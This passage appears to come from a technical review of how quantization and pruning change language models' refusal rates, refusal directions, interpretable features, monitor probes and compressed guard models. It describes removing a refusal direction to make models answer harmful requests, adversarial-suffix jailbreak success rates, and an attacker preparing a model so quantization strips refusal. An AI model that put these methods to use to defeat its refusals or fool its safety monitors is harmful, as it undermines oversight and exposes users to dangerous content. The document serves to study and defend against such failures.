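| Real rounding | −0.02, +0.03, −0.01, 0 | 0.10, −0.50, 0.30, 0.70 |
| Sign-reversed | +0.02, −0.03, +0.01, 0 | 0.14, −0.56, 0.32, 0.70 |
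| Shuffled | 0, −0.02, +0.03, −0.01 | 0.12, −0.55, 0.34, 0.69 |
| Gaussian | +0.025, +0.010, −0.015, −0.021 | 0.145, −0.520, 0.295, 0.679 |
| Half-size | −0.01, +0.015, −0.005, 0 | 0.11, −0.515, 0.305, 0.70 |

Shuffling moved errors only within a group of 64 weights, so each group kept its own set of error values. For the Gaussian control, Kaya drew new random errors and scaled them so that each row of a weight matrix had the same overall error as before. Kaya also made a version with these errors doubled. All of these models ran at 16 bits. To check the method, Kaya added the real rounding errors to the 16-bit weights, and both shifts reappeared (+4.8 and −10.7 points).

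| Errors added | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign-reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random-noise versions produced an average shift of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, neither significantly different from zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the sign of the estimated shift in both models, although neither reversed shift was significant by itself. So neither model seems to have a strong tendency to shift in one direction under any disturbance of this size.

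In the expansion behind the theory of unequal loss, the gradient term changes sign when the errors are reversed, but the curvature term doesn't. This suggests splitting each model's shift into two parts. Half the difference between the real and reversed shifts gives the part that changes sign, which is +4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 in Llama. Half their sum gives the part that stays the same, which is +1.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 in Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift may therefore be a lean that remains when the errors are reversed.

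The half-size errors are the most worrying for anyone who relies on perplexity. They raised Llama's perplexity by only about 0.5 per cent, too little for most checks to detect, but reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points. Between the half-size and double-size versions, the errors grow fourfold, while Llama's shift in compliance grew threefold and its loss of likelihood more than fortyfold. This may be because Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. The original predicts those replies about as well as any nearby model could, so the gradient there is close to zero and small errors barely reduce likelihood. Refusal is not at a similar optimum, so small errors can change it more.

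### Is rounding worse than a typical random error?

These results don't show that rounding affects refusal more than random noise does. Kaya calls both shifts specific to the rounding error, which is right in the sense that a different error would have given a different shift. But one Gaussian draw raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3, and each change is significant on its own. Judging by the spread of the six random versions, a seventh could plausibly shift compliance by anywhere from about −15 to +13 points, a range that includes the real build's −10.3. For Qwen2.5-3B the range is about −5 to +6, and the real shift is at its upper edge. Perhaps every error of this size moves refusal in its own direction, sometimes by a lot, and rounding is no exception, but six random versions are too few to tell.

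For Llama, the shuffled versions produced an average shift of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian draws averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps large errors in the groups that already had them, whereas the Gaussian control spreads them along the whole row. If the difference isn't due to chance, some of Llama's shift comes from which groups have the largest errors, regardless of how the errors are arranged within those groups.

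Other quantizers, whose errors have different structures, gave these shifts in the same two tests:

| Quantizer | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Default round-to-nearest | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which agrees with Kadadekar's finding that this format barely changed refusal in six other models. It still changed the label on 15.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's requests and 11.5 per cent of Llama's. Its slightly larger size doesn't explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build with the same 5 bits per weight shifted by +4.1 points. These differences between builds could explain some of the disagreement between audits, since two auditors can test the same model at the same number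 of bits and correctly report different results.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* that different quantizers do the most damage on largely the same inputs. This finding and Kaya's can both hold, because Chang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse the predictions became, while Kaya measured which way refusals moved. An input near a boundary can be sensitive to every quantizer's errors, while the particular errors determine which side it ends up on.

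### A change of threshold

Llama's lower compliance with jailbreaks looks like the threshold shift already described, because the 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style. The model became more likely to refuse requests in that style, without getting better or worse at recognising harm. Its refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests fell by only 0.4 points.

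The two Qwen models, by contrast, refused fewer harmless requests. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell by 6.4 points on plain harmless requests, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 8.6 points on harmless requests written in jailbreak style. Each model therefore refused either more of both harmful and harmless requests or fewer of both. This doesn't support the selective-loss hypothesis, but the experiment didn't fully test it because it included no matched distinction unrelated to safety.

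The evidence on harmless requests is fairly limited. The jailbreak-style set has only 210 requests, and Kaya hadn't registered that comparison in advance. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled only the supplied-start test, so the evidence for Llama's shift comes from model judges. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, found a similar drop of 7.2 points in unsafe replies. All three models are small, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones may be steadier.

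### Matched noise in tests of capability

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, compared how quantization and noise of the same size affect general ability rather than safety. They added noise to the weights and activations of four models, matching its size to the error from 8-bit quantization, and tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. Noise did about as much damage as quantization in the BLOOM models and more in the LLaMA models.

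Performance depended on which values received the most noise and hardly at all on the shape of the noise distribution. Noise that grew with the size of each value did the least damage in every model, while noise concentrated on the small values almost destroyed performance. Errors of the same total size can therefore have very different effects on capability too.

A later study, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026), found that rounding can be either better or worse than noise. The researchers rounded only the activations, not the weights. When they rounded the activations at one point in the model to 3 bits, the models kept 0.1 per cent of their ability to continue a repeated sequence. The models kept 68 per cent with Gaussian noise of the same size, and 70 per cent with the real rounding errors after their signs were randomised.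 Rounding did more damage here mainly because outliers make the rounding step so coarse that most small activations become zero. This removes part of the signal in a coordinated way, which random noise doesn't do.

When the researchers rotated the activations before rounding them to 4 bits, the rounding behaved more like random noise and sometimes did less damage. Of the 777 factual questions Llama-3.2-3B had answered correctly, it got 227 wrong after rotation and rounding, compared with 506 under Gaussian noise that raised perplexity by about the same amount.

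In each of four models, rounding at the best 4-bit setting lost 43 to 51 per cent of the facts that none of the other three models had, but at most 19 per cent of those that all three had. Obscure facts were therefore more fragile in these experiments, unlike in the tests of weight quantization on PopQA. Noise gave the same pattern, so the fragility isn't particular to rounding.

### Random noise and the safety basin

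Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested random noise that was not designed to imitate quantization. They shifted the weights of four chat models in random directions and sent each altered model 80 plainly harmful requests. Small shifts left the refusal rate unchanged, but it collapsed once the shifts passed a certain size. The researchers call the range of shifts over which refusal holds steady a safety basin. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

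Peng and colleagues measured distance as a fraction of the size of each layer's own weights. On that scale, Kaya's 4-bit rounding errors are about 0.09. At a distance of 0.25 in one direction, the smaller Llama 2 still answered an arithmetic question correctly but gave advice on spreading computer viruses. At 0.25 in the opposite direction, it refused to give that advice but no longer solved the arithmetic problem. This is a single example, but it fits Kaya's finding that reversing an error can reverse its effect.

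A flat basin for plain requests is compatible with Kaya's shifts, because models usually refuse such requests by wide margins. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks were much more sensitive, and that small random changes to the weights often made them fail. But they had only six jailbreaks for Llama 2, and only four worked on the unaltered model.

Researchers disagree about whether the basin is special to safety. Peng and colleagues concluded that it is, because scores on three academic subjects changed gradually with distance. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but only when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, not when they measured likelihood. The safety basin was as wide as the basic-ability basin in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but much narrower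 in a Mistral model, which suggests that safety is not unusually fragile in every model.

Tests with random directions also underestimate the worst case. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions left refusal intact at a given distance. But when they searched for the most damaging direction of the same length, even a short move along it destroyed refusal and every other ability. *AsFT* (2025) reports a smaller difference between directions. A model could move far along the line between its versions before and after safety training and stay safe, but only a short way in harmful directions perpendicular to that line. Ordinary rounding should rarely come near the worst case because it isn't aimed in a damaging direction, though an attacker who prepares a model for quantization can aim for one.

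### Quantization beside unmatched noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that safety declined more steadily in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured attack success with two classifiers and by checking responses for opening phrases typical of refusals.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Opening phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
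| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.43 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.75 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.33 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The weakest weight noise raised perplexity nearly three times as much as 4-bit rounding did, yet rounding led to more successful attacks by all three measures. This appears to be some of the better evidence that rounding harms refusal more than it harms language ability, but Liu and colleagues didn't match the noise to the rounding error. They added noise of the same absolute size to every parameter, including some that quantizers normally leave alone, which could have raised perplexity without affecting refusal much. Kaya's experiments also suggest that another build of the same model might have shifted less, or in the other direction. A fairer comparison would use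 several quantizers and many noise draws, match the noise to the rounding error in each weight matrix, and include harmless requests.

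## Refusal directions, features and monitor probes inside compressed models

A refusal rate is based only on a model's replies, so it can't show whether a compressed model that answers harmful requests has stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones or still distinguishes them and answers anyway. Several researchers have examined models' activations to find out. Their results also matter for monitor probes, which take activations as input instead of text.

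### Computing a refusal direction

The standard method, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. A researcher runs both sets through the model and records the activations in the residual stream at one layer and one token position after the request. The difference between the two averages is a candidate direction:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

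Each layer and position gives a candidate direction, and the researcher chooses one by testing which controls refusal on other requests. Removing the right direction from the activations should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Removal changes the activations x to x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1.

Suppose the average activations are (3, 1, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0, 1). A request with activations (2, 5, 1) has a projection of 2.24, which is its position along the direction. Removing the direction leaves (0, 5, 0). The second number doesn't change because it plays no part in refusal here.

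After compressing the model, the researcher can repeat the calculation and compare the old and new directions by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions almost never have a cosine similarity outside ±0.05.

### Directions in quantized and pruned models

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) applied this method to two chat models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They quantized each with an 8-bit method and with AWQ, and pruned half the weights with Wanda or, for Llama 2 only, by magnitude. Wanda needs sample text, so they ran it once on ordinary instructions and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. The last column shows how often harmful requests succeeded with an adversarial suffix, a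 string of characters chosen to defeat refusal. Before compression, the rates were 9 per cent for Llama 2 and 1 per cent for Llama 3.

| Model | Compression | Cosine with original | Same layer and position | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8-bit | 0.996 | Yes | – |
| Llama 2 7B | AWQ | 0.996 | Yes | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.539 | No | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, refusal sample | 0.351 | No | 13% |
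| Llama 2 7B | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | No | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8-bit | 0.990 | Yes | – |
| Llama 3 8B | AWQ | 0.994 | Yes | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.902 | Yes | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, refusal sample | 0.732 | No | 4% |

Refusal still depended on a single direction in every compressed model. Removing the new direction made the model answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

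Quantization barely moved the refusal direction. Pruning may have moved it a long way, but the low cosines in four of the five pruned models could also come from comparing directions taken from different places. In those four, the selection step chose a different layer or token position than before pruning, and directions from different places can differ even in an uncompressed model. In the fifth, the step chose the same place as before, and the cosine was 0.902. Comparing directions at one fixed layer and token position would show how much pruning itself rotates the direction.

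Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this change of direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones, but their own pruned models fit that explanation poorly. In both Llama models, pruning with the refusal sample moved the direction further than pruning with the ordinary sample, yet fewer attacks succeeded. This agrees with the calibration argument that a sample containing harmful requests protects refusal, but it makes the cosine a poor guide to a pruned model's safety. Chhabra and Khalili also report no attack results for their quantized models and rely on earlier studies for the claim that these are safer. They list a compression rate of 50 per cent for every method, so their AWQ models may use more than the usual 4 bits.

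### Strengthening the original direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili then tried to repair the pruned models. At the layer where they had found the original direction, they changed the weight matrices W that write to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W.$$

The repair multiplies the layer's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. With α set to 0.01 or 0.02, the effect depends heavily on the length of r. The repair takes little compute, but it fills in some of the zeros that pruning created in that layer.

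Attack success fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose slightly in one. Most of the recoveries were partial. For Llama 2 pruned with the ordinary sample, the success rate of suffix attacks fell by 41 per cent, from 24 to about 14 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Llama 2 answered 60 per cent of plain harmful requests after magnitude pruning and about 48 per cent after the repair, compared with 16 per cent for the original. Some improvements were tiny, such as a relative fall of 18.4 per cent from a rate of 1 per cent, which is less than one request in the set of 100.

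Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 2 percentage points. None of those tests contains harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so the repair may have worked partly by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

### Intact directions in models that refuse less

Kadadekar measured the refusal direction in 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, many of which had lost a large share of their refusals. The cosine similarity between each build's refusal direction and the original model's stayed above 0.97, even in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, had fallen by 68 points. Cosine similarity didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the others, and neither did changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply or in how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

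One explanation is that quantization caused less of the loss of refusal than the audit suggested. The audit's behavioural baselines ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, but the original models in this comparison of directions ran in the same library as the builds. If a missing prompt format caused much of the collapse in refusal, we would expect the refusal direction to stay intact.

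But quantization could also have reduced refusal without moving the direction, because the cosine measures only how closely two directions align. Suppose harmful requests average 6 along the refusal direction, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses any request above 4. If compression lowers every request's value by 3, the averages become 3 and −1. The difference between the averages is the same, so the cosine is still 1, but the model now answers most harmful requests.

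Averaging also hides noise. Chhabra and Khalili averaged over 128 requests of each kind, which shrinks independent errors about elevenfold. Rounding could therefore push many individual requests across the refusal boundary while barely changing the averages. Even if a request keeps its position along the direction, the model's response could change, because the later layers that turn that position into words also have rounding errors in their weights.

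For each build in the matched-noise experiment, Kaya measured position instead of orientation by projecting the activations just before the reply onto the original model's refusal direction. A lower projection should go with more compliance. The table shows the average change in projection from the original model for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Errors added | Test | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
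|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size | Supplied start | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| Real 4-bit build | Supplied start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Double-size | Supplied start | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| Sign-reversed | Supplied start | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| MXFP4 | Supplied start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Real 4-bit build | Jailbreaks | −1.42 | −2.3 |

A lower projection did not consistently go with higher compliance. The first four rows fit that pattern, but the other two don't. MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian controls lowered the projection nearly as much as the default 4-bit build without increasing compliance. The default build lowered the projection most on jailbreaks, where its compliance didn't rise. Across all 15 builds given a supplied start, the rank correlation was −0.44, which is not statistically significant.

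The correlation was slightly stronger for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, at −0.54 across 14 builds. The default 4-bit build raised the projection by 0.13, consistent with its extra refusals. But doubling the rounding errors lowered the projection by 0.33, even though that version complied least of all. Measuring the refusal direction's orientation or a request's average position along it therefore cannot replace testing the model's replies.

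### More rounding error in safety-associated neurons

Kadadekar also compared quantization error in different neurons, the units inside a layer. In each layer examined, the 5 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts counted as safety-associated. Across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, far more than chance would explain.

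This seems to favour selective loss, but the way the neurons were chosen could produce the same result. Neurons that respond very differently to two sets of prompts may simply have large activations or weights, and large weights tend to have large rounding errors. A control would be to choose neurons by their response to tax and accounting questions and check whether they also have extra error. The extra error was also no greater in the builds that lost the most refusals, so it doesn't explain why only some builds became dangerous.

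### Damage to individual features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, so researchers use features to describe what a model is computing. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether features found in an original model behave the same way after quantization.

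Duan ran the same 500,000 tokens through original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B, applied the same fixed autoencoder to both sets of activations, and correlated each feature's values before and after quantization. Duan classed a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. One perplexity column comes from a test on short, separate blocks of text, and the other from a test on long, overlapping passages.

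| Bits | Perplexity, short blocks | Perplexity, long passages | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | – | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | – | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, only 51.3 per cent of the active features survived, although perplexity improved on long passages and worsened only on short blocks. The 7-bit build is a firmer example of a change that perplexity doesn't reveal, because perplexity improved on both tests while nearly a fifth of the features were degraded. The original model's perplexity was surprisingly high, at 459 on short blocks and 46 on long passages, so the tests may not reflect its normal performance. This weakens any conclusion from small improvements.

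The quantizer was also cruder than those in common use, because it used one scale for each output channel of a weight matrix rather than one for each small group of weights. This helps explain why perplexity rose by 46 per cent at 4 bits, far more than in a typical 4-bit build. A Q4_K_M file may therefore preserve many more features than the 4-bit row shows.

A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. At 6 bits, 5 per cent of features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92 per cent in the quarter with the highest. Features that were active more often were, if anything, less likely to survive. A weak feature's signal is harder to distinguish from the rounding error, whether the feature is common or rare.

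However, Duan counted only the 7,144 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand. A feature for nerve agents or suicide methods would probably be active far less often in ordinary text, so the study doesn't show whether such a feature survives compression.

Pruning tended to damage the same features. Duan removed the smallest 16 per cent of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity by about as much as 6-bit rounding. Across features, the damage from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.98, though more features failed to survive pruning (61.4 per cent) than rounding (48.7 per cent). This shared pattern is evidence that faint signals are vulnerable to compression in general. The study didn't identify which features relate to harm or test whether damaging them changes the model's replies, so its results don't concern safety in particular.

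### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

With so many features blurred, one might expect monitor probes to fail. In a separate benchmark, Duan trained linear probes on two original chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze them and applied them to altered versions of each model. The probes covered four distinctions:

- harmful and harmless prompts
- high-stakes and low-stakes situations, written from templates
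- text with and without personal information
- unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them

Each probe took as input the activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of every probe on different samples of the training data and measured their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Duan counted a drop in AUC as large if it was at least 0.05, and counted a probe as having become unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

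For comparison, Duan also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Some versions merged the add-on into the weights. QLoRA trains it on top of a model already quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format.

| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
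| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused 16 large drops in 840 tests, or 1.9 per cent, and no probe became unusable. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43 to 54 per cent of tests. When the cutoff for a large drop was set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate stayed below 7 per cent for quantization and above 35 per cent for every kind of fine-tuning.

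The 840 tests come from only seven quantized models, two versions of Gemma and five of Qwen, each of which Duan tested 120 times with different probes. Tests on the same model are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 840 independent tests would. Duan calculated the confidence interval for the 1.9 per cent figure, 1.2 to 3.1, as if every test were independent, so it is probably too narrow.

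QLoRA's higher failure rate doesn't show that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially harmful. Duan's QLoRA add-on was trained only for safety behaviour, while the LoRA figures are averages over add-ons for safety, privacy and general instructions. A fair comparison would use the same training data with and without quantization.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated part of this work in October 2026. They trained probes on XSTest's harmful and harmless requests and averaged the results over the same six layers. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B lowered AUC by only 0.3 points out of 100 at 8 bits and 0.2 with NF4. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 2.3 and 3.6 points. Fine-tuning again lowered AUC more, by 8.0 to 9.8 points on the 3B model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the 7B model.

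The losses on the 3-billion-weight model are below Duan's cutoff for a large drop but much bigger than Duan's medians for quantization. The difference between the two Qwen models suggests that a small model may need its own check even at 8 bits. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's Gemma model is even smaller.

### Realigning a probe without new labels

When fine-tuning made a probe unreliable, the distinction was usually still present in the activations. In 42 tests, Duan trained new probes on the altered models, and the median new probe recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had moved the distinction to a different direction, which the original frozen probe could no longer detect.

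Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan tried a cheaper repair called label-free realignment:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and altered models.
2. Fit a map A that turns the altered model's activations back into the original's.
3. Apply A to each new set of activations before giving them to the frozen probe.

Of 216 tests, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was fairly lenient, requiring a probe only to recover half its lost AUC or return above 0.70, but recoveries were often better than that. For example, probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps that Duan fitted to mismatched prompts failed, so the gains came from the correspondence between the two models.

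Bakker and Louizos avoid most of the problem by changing the probe's input. Their probe uses how similar a prompt's activations are to those for a fixed set of example prompts, combining several layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, quantization lowered this probe's AUC by at most 0.4 points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary probe. An operator who quantizes a small model could therefore use either this probe or Duan's repair, although Duan tested the repair on fine-tuning rather than quantization.

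### Danger recognition at 8 and 4 bits

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured danger recognition without training a probe. Their method estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely later in the output. At the end of each prompt, they took the 100 highest-ranked tokens at every layer and counted those on a list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They calculated how well the total count separated 313 forbidden requests from 320 harmless requests with alarming wording. Replies count as harmful in the table if a separate grading model scored them above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

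| Model | AUC, original | AUC, 8-bit | AUC, 4-bit | Harmful replies, original → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

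Eight-bit quantization changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, only the smallest model became clearly worse at separating the two kinds of request, and it gave slightly fewer harmful replies than it did before quantization.

Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly makes models more willing to comply with dangerous requests. Words such as "sure" and "step" became relatively more prominent on those requests in the three ordinary Qwen models at 4 bits. But Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that polite refusals contain some of the same words, and none of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, so the models' behaviour gives the claim little support.

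They also suggest that 4-bit rounding partly undid the removal of the refusal direction in the last model, because its AUC rose from 0.593 to 0.679. But both AUCs are based on very small counts. On forbidden requests, the model averaged 18.5 safety words over all layers before quantization and 15.2 after, compared with 442 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. AUC rose because the count on harmless requests fell further, from 19.1 to 13.5. The 4-bit model still refused none of the forbidden requests.

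Another problem is that the word list includes "cannot" and "apologize", so the measure mixes recognizing danger with preparing to refuse. This could be why AUC was so low in the model without a refusal direction. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. If so, removing one would not necessarily remove the other.

The model with extra safety training illustrates that even an uncompressed model can distinguish harmful requests internally without refusing them. Its AUC was 0.976, yet the grader scored about a third of its replies as harmful. Its developers had penalised unnecessary refusals, so it typically said that a request was illegal and then offered something else, which the grader often scored as harmful.

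### How probes survive when features are blurred

The feature study and the probe benchmark conflict less than they appear to. Part of the difference in their results comes from the quantizers, since the feature study used one scale per output channel while the benchmark used finer methods such as AWQ and NF4. The rest may come from how many features a probe can use.

Suppose each of 100 features has the value +1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, and rounding adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to each. Each feature's correlation with its original values is then 0.71, so all 100 would count as degraded. A monitor that used one feature would get about 16 per cent of requests wrong, but a monitor that added up all 100 would almost never be wrong, because its signal would be ±100 and the standard deviation of its error would be only 10.

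Real rounding errors are not fully independent, because many features share the same activations. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the error in the total would grow from 10 to about 33, and the monitor would misclassify roughly one request in 800. Errors that all push the same way are more dangerous, because adding more features doesn't cancel them. Duan suggests that quantization seldom produces large coordinated movements because quantizers are designed to preserve the model's function, while fine-tuning is not.

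If this account is right, a monitor for a broad distinction, such as that between harmful and harmless requests, should withstand quantization better than one that relies on a few faint features. The benchmark provides only weak evidence for this. None of the 16 large drops from quantization occurred in the high-stakes monitor, whose template-based examples were probably the easiest to separate. The paper's comparison of the four monitors otherwise combines quantization with fine-tuning. Personal-information probes had the most large drops overall, at 57 per cent, but most of the tests behind that figure used fine-tuned models.

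### Low false-positive rates, rare harms and pruned models

A deployed monitor usually has to work at a low false-positive rate, where AUC can be misleading. Duan also recorded recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and the median loss was 10 percentage points for the harmfulness probes and 12 for the high-stakes ones. These medians cover all 2,520 tests, two-thirds of which involved fine-tuning, so they don't measure the loss from quantization alone.

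The detection rate at a low false-positive rate would also be noisy, because the test sets are small. With about 150 harmless examples, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent allows only one false flag, so a single unusual example can set the threshold. The probes trained on XSTest were tested on only about 75 safe requests, where the same rate allows no false flags. AUC also does not show how many harmful requests a probe would miss if an operator kept the threshold set before compression.

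The monitors covered harm in general, not separate categories such as biological weapons or self-harm. The averaging argument is weakest for rare categories, because a narrow distinction may rely on a few features, and the autoencoder study excluded the rarest features. The probes also used activations from the end of the prompt. In a check on 12 tests, AUC fell by 0.082 after a model update for probes that used the reply, compared with 0.030 for probes that used the prompt. A quantized model often writes a different reply from the original, so monitors of replies need their own tests.

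Both probe studies tested quantization only on models with at most about 7 billion weights, and neither included a pruned model. Chhabra and Khalili's results are a reason to test pruning separately. If a probe lies along the original refusal direction, and the pruned model's refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with it, the probe picks up only 54 per cent of the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. The probe could then fail even though a new one trained on the pruned model would work well.

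The quantization tests also have no probe for an unrelated distinction, such as tax versus accounting questions. Losses on most models were small, so a large selective loss in the broad distinctions tested is unlikely. But Qwen2.5-3B lost 2 to 4 points, and only a matched control could show whether quantization weakened the harmful–harmless distinction in particular or every distinction of similar strength.

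## Compressed guard models and harm classifiers

Unlike a monitor probe, a guard model is big enough to be worth compressing. It runs on every request and may also run on every reply, and on a phone it uses memory that the chat model also needs. Few researchers have measured how compression affects a guard model, and most of them changed something else at the same time.

### Meta's guard for phones

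In the most detailed early example, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta (2024) turned Llama 3.2 1B, a 2.8 GB language model, into a 0.4 GB guard that runs on an Android phone. The guard labels a conversation safe or unsafe and names the categories of harm in unsafe ones.

1. They removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, choosing those that changed the residual stream least. In the remaining layers they removed about a fifth of the feed-forward neurons, choosing those with the lowest average squared activation on the training data. This left 2.1 GB.
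2. They trained the model on safety labels while rounding its weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8, so that training could compensate for the rounding. This left 0.9 GB.
3. They rounded the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, to 4 bits without further training. This left 0.5 GB.
4. They cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a guard needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers.

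The guard also learned to imitate a larger guard with 8 billion weights, which raised its F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training. (The paper's introduction names Llama Guard 2 as this teacher, and its methods section names Llama Guard 3.)

The table compares the result with Llama Guard 3-1B, a 16-bit guard that Meta built from the same language model, on Meta's internal test set.

| Language | F1, 16-bit | F1, compressed | False positives, 16-bit | False positives, compressed |
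|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
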